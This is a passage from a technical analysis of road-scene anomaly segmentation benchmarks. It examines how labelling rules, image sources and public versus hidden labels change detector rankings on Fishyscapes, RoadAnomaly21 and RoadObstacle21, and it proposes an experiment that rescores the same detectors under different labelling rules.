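| Road inpainting, maximized entropy | RoadObstacle21, motorway | 83.1 to 64.3 | RoadObstacle21, cracked road | 21.0 to 77.1 | Yes |

The last two rows are useful as controls because the same team labelled all the images in each row by the same written policy, and the order still changed. The RoadAnomaly21 validation set has only ten images, so chance could explain much of the change there. The motorway and cracked-road subsets have 30 and 40 images, and the lead swings from 19 points one way to 56 points the other, so large reversals can evidently happen without a change in labelling rule. The cracked road is surrounded by snow, and Chan and colleagues note that cracks can trigger false alarms.

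PEBAL's AP of 5.0% on RoadObstacle21 is the most extreme result in the table. Prevalence in RoadObstacle21 is 0.31%, nearly the same as in the Fishyscapes set where PEBAL reached 64.4%. Its evaluation also covers only the road, which is usually the easier task. The cause must be something in the images, most likely unfamiliar road surfaces.

### What else differs between the sets

Labelling is one of many differences between the two sets on which SynBoost and maximized entropy change places.

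| Property | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | RoadAnomaly21, test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.28% | 14.4% |
| Average size of an anomaly region | 0.13% of the image | 4.12% of the image |
| Position of anomalies | Mostly near the centre | Anywhere |
| Types of anomaly | 7 | 26 |
| Scenes | 12 | 100 |
| Location | Germany | Worldwide |
| Weather | Clear | Clear and snow |
| Camera | Same set-up as Cityscapes | Many cameras, photographs from the web |
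| Pixels left out of the score | 18.6% | 4.0% |
| Labels | Public | Hidden |

Only the void row follows directly from the labelling policy, though the policy also affects which objects count towards prevalence, region size and the number of types. The camera probably affects the scores a good deal. Chan and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis method's strong results on Fishyscapes to the images' similarity to Cityscapes. On an unfamiliar street, the method can give the whole scene high anomaly scores.

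Public labels give developers an advantage, regardless of which objects are labelled as anomalies, because developers can use them to choose between versions of a method. Tian and colleagues, for example, used results on the public validation sets to choose which saved version of PEBAL to submit. The SynBoost team also compared versions of its method on the Fishyscapes validation images. Neither team could do this on the RoadAnomaly21 test set, whose labels are hidden.

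Four of the sets that Chan and colleagues tested form a rough two-by-two comparison. Two come from the Lost and Found recordings, and two are the group's own. In each pair, the score covers most of the image for one set and only the road for the other. All values are percentages.

| Test set | Source of images | Scored area | AP, SynBoost | AP, maximized entropy | FPR95, SynBoost | FPR95, maximized entropy |
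|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | Lost and Found | Whole image | 64.9 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 37.7 |
| Lost and Found, NoKnown | Lost and Found | Road | 81.8 | 77.9 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | Whole image | 56.4 | 85.5 | 61.9 | 15.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Varied Swiss and German roads | Road | 70.3 | 85.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

On both metrics, the ranking of the methods changes with the source of the images. SynBoost leads on both Lost and Found sets, although their labels and scored areas differ, and maximized entropy leads on both newer sets. The scored area seems to affect the size of the lead rather than which method leads. On the Lost and Found recordings, SynBoost's lead in AP is 21 points when the whole image is scored and 4 when only the road is.

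This counts against labelling as the main cause of the best-known reversal. But the comparison covers only two methods on four sets, and the sets within each pair contain different images. It also can't rule out that treating some objects in RoadAnomaly21 differently would have narrowed the 29-point gap.

### Road Anomaly and its revision

RoadAnomaly21 is a revision of Road Anomaly, but comparing scores on the two does not isolate the effect of labelling, because Chan and colleagues changed the images as well as the labels. If all 68 new images are in the 100-image test set, only 32 of the original 60 remain.

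The annotation also changed. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* describes marking the original anomalies by hand with GrabCut, a tool that turns a rough selection into an outline. Every unmarked pixel counted as normal, including any in a gap between an animal's legs or on an unknown object in the background. Chan and colleagues redrew the labels with a void value for such cases.

Nayal and colleagues report four detectors on both sets. All values are percentages.

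| Detector | AP, Road Anomaly | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, Road Anomaly | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA without outlier training | 78.5 | 86.1 | 11.8 | 15.9 |
| RbA with outlier training | 85.4 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| PEBAL | 44.4 | 49.1 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| SynBoost | 38.2 | 56.4 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

All four score 5 to 18 AP points higher on the revised set. The missing void label could explain some of this. If a detector flags the whole outline of a cow, including the gap between its legs, the gap counts as a false alarm with a very high score under the old labels. In the worked example, that kind of pixel lowered AP the most.

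But relabelling such pixels as void should normally improve FPR95 too, and FPR95 got worse for three of the four detectors. A higher share of anomaly pixels in the new set would raise AP without improving FPR95, and harder images would make FPR95 worse. We can't separate these effects without the pixel shares of the original set. PEBAL and SynBoost also swap places in AP, but PEBAL has a much better FPR95 on both sets, so their AP reversal is a weaker case than the one between SynBoost and maximized entropy.

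Researchers have continued to use the unrevised set. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) uses it in the main experiments and reports results on the revised set in the supplement. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), which introduced Mask2Anomaly, lists the two sets in separate columns and then averages over all its test sets, so any image in both counts twice.

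Zheng and colleagues (2025) also report results on the 60-image set, as does *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025), whose first author is Laith Nayal, not the Nazir Nayal of RbA. Yan and Elger were still reporting results on it in July 2026. A likely reason is that the set's labels are public, so a team can score dozens of versions of a detector in an afternoon, while the revised test set requires a submission to the organisers.

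Some papers call the old set "RoadAnomaly", which is easy to confuse with the new set, RoadAnomaly21. The number of images is a safer way to tell them apart. Lost and Found is also easy to confuse with its Fishyscapes version. Galesso and colleagues describe a set called "Fishyscapes - LostAndFound" with 1,203 test images, which is the size of the original Lost and Found test set. Readers can't tell from that description whether the children and bicycles count as anomalies.

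### An experiment to isolate the labels

No published study seems to rescore one set of predictions under different rules for what counts as an anomaly. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* comes closest by comparing whole-image and road-only results, but this changes the region of interest without changing which objects on the road count as anomalies.

Chan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a post-processing filter. By default, they discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 and 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21. Without this filter, maximized entropy's region-based F1 score falls from 54.2% to 30.3% on RoadObstacle21, but only from 34.5% to 34.4% on RoadAnomaly21. The underlying anomaly scores are the same with and without the filter, so these changes come from the filter alone.

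A direct test of labelling would be cheap, because the detectors only have to run once:

1. Choose about ten detectors of different kinds and save their anomaly scores for every pixel.
2. Have annotators outline the disputed regions in each image and sort them into groups, such as unlisted vehicles, unknown objects off the road, and gaps inside anomalies.
3. Build one ground truth for each combination of rules. With three groups that can each be void, normal or anomaly, there are 27.
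4. Compute AP and FPR95 for every detector under every ground truth, and count how many pairs of detectors change order.
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the images, to see which changes depend on a few pictures.

It would help to compute AP at a fixed prevalence as well. If a detector's AP rises after rickshaws are relabelled as anomalies, the fixed-prevalence AP would indicate how much of the rise comes from better-ranked pixels and how much from the larger number of anomalous pixels. Training each detector several times would help in judging the size of the label effect, which has little practical importance if it is smaller than the difference between two runs.

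Outsiders could do this on Road Anomaly, Lost and Found or the Fishyscapes validation images, whose labels are public. The organisers of RoadAnomaly21 could run an even simpler version, because they have both the old and the new labels for the images kept from Road Anomaly. They could score the same detectors on those images with each set of labels, and any difference in scores would come only from the revised labels.

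Comparing scores from different papers does not reliably show the effect of labelling choices. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, Chan and colleagues report an AP of 64.9% for SynBoost and 44.3% for maximized entropy, while Nayal and colleagues report 60.6% and 41.3%. The FPR95 values agree to within about 0.1 points for both methods, which suggests that the predictions were much the same and that the label files or the calculation of AP differed. An AP gap of 3 or 4 points between papers may therefore have nothing to do with the detectors.

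### Leading scores in 2025 and 2026

The highest published scores are now close to the maximum on most of these sets. The table gives the best results from the papers discussed here, and the public leaderboards may contain higher ones. *OoDDINO* (2025) presents a detector that classifies anomalies in stages, from coarse to fine. The detector by Zheng and colleagues is called SOTA.

| Test set | Detector | Date of paper | AP | FPR95 | Images behind the score |
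|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | OoDDINO | July 2025 | 95.3% | 0.27% | Probably 30, public labels |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | OoDDINO | July 2025 | 93.1% | 0.06% | Probably 100, public labels |
| Road Anomaly | OoDDINO | Listed in October 2025 | 95.2% | 2.1% | 60, public labels |
| RoadAnomaly21 | SOTA | 2025 | 96.4% | 1.9% | Probably 10, public labels |
| RoadAnomaly21 | RbA | 2022 | 90.9% | 11.6% | 100, hidden labels |
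| RoadObstacle21 | SOTA | 2025 | 98.3% | 0.04% | Probably 30, public labels |
| RoadObstacle21 | RbA | 2022 | 91.8% | 0.5% | 327, hidden labels |

Judging by their baselines, Zheng and colleagues' AP results probably come from the validation images. For RoadAnomaly21, they list 40.4% AP for the softmax score, 68.8% for SynBoost and 80.7% for maximized entropy, exactly the figures that Chan and colleagues published for their ten validation images. On the 100 test images, the same methods score 28.0%, 56.4% and 85.5%. The RoadObstacle21 baselines also match that benchmark's validation figures. However, Zheng and colleagues' region-based results use baselines from the full test sets.

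The distinction matters because the ten validation images contain only 16 anomaly regions, and Chan and colleagues warn that they do not represent the test data. Eight of the ten methods they tested had a higher AP on the validation images than on the test set, and image resynthesis was 24 points higher. Yan and Elger's 92.8% AP on RoadAnomaly21, from July 2026, also comes from those ten images. RbA's 90.9% is therefore the highest score in the table that clearly reflects the full hidden test set.

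The Road Anomaly figure for OoDDINO is second-hand, from a ranking by Nayal, Salloum and colleagues. They also give RbA an AP of 90.3%, about 5 points more than the RbA paper reports. Their table marks PEBAL as needing no training, although their text correctly describes it as trained on outliers. Zheng and colleagues report 92.5% on Road Anomaly for a method named SOTA.

A claim to the best score usually covers only the methods in the paper's own table. Yan and Elger write that their detector surpasses all outlier-trained methods in AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where it reaches 75.0% with its optional text prompts. However, a method called SOTA, which trains on COCO outliers, had already reached 76.1% in 2025.

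By the precision formula, at the prevalence of the Fishyscapes validation set, OoDDINO's FPR95 of 0.06% corresponds to a precision of about 82% at 95% recall. SOTA's FPR95 of 3.5% corresponds to a precision of about 7%, or some 13 false-alarm pixels for every correct one.
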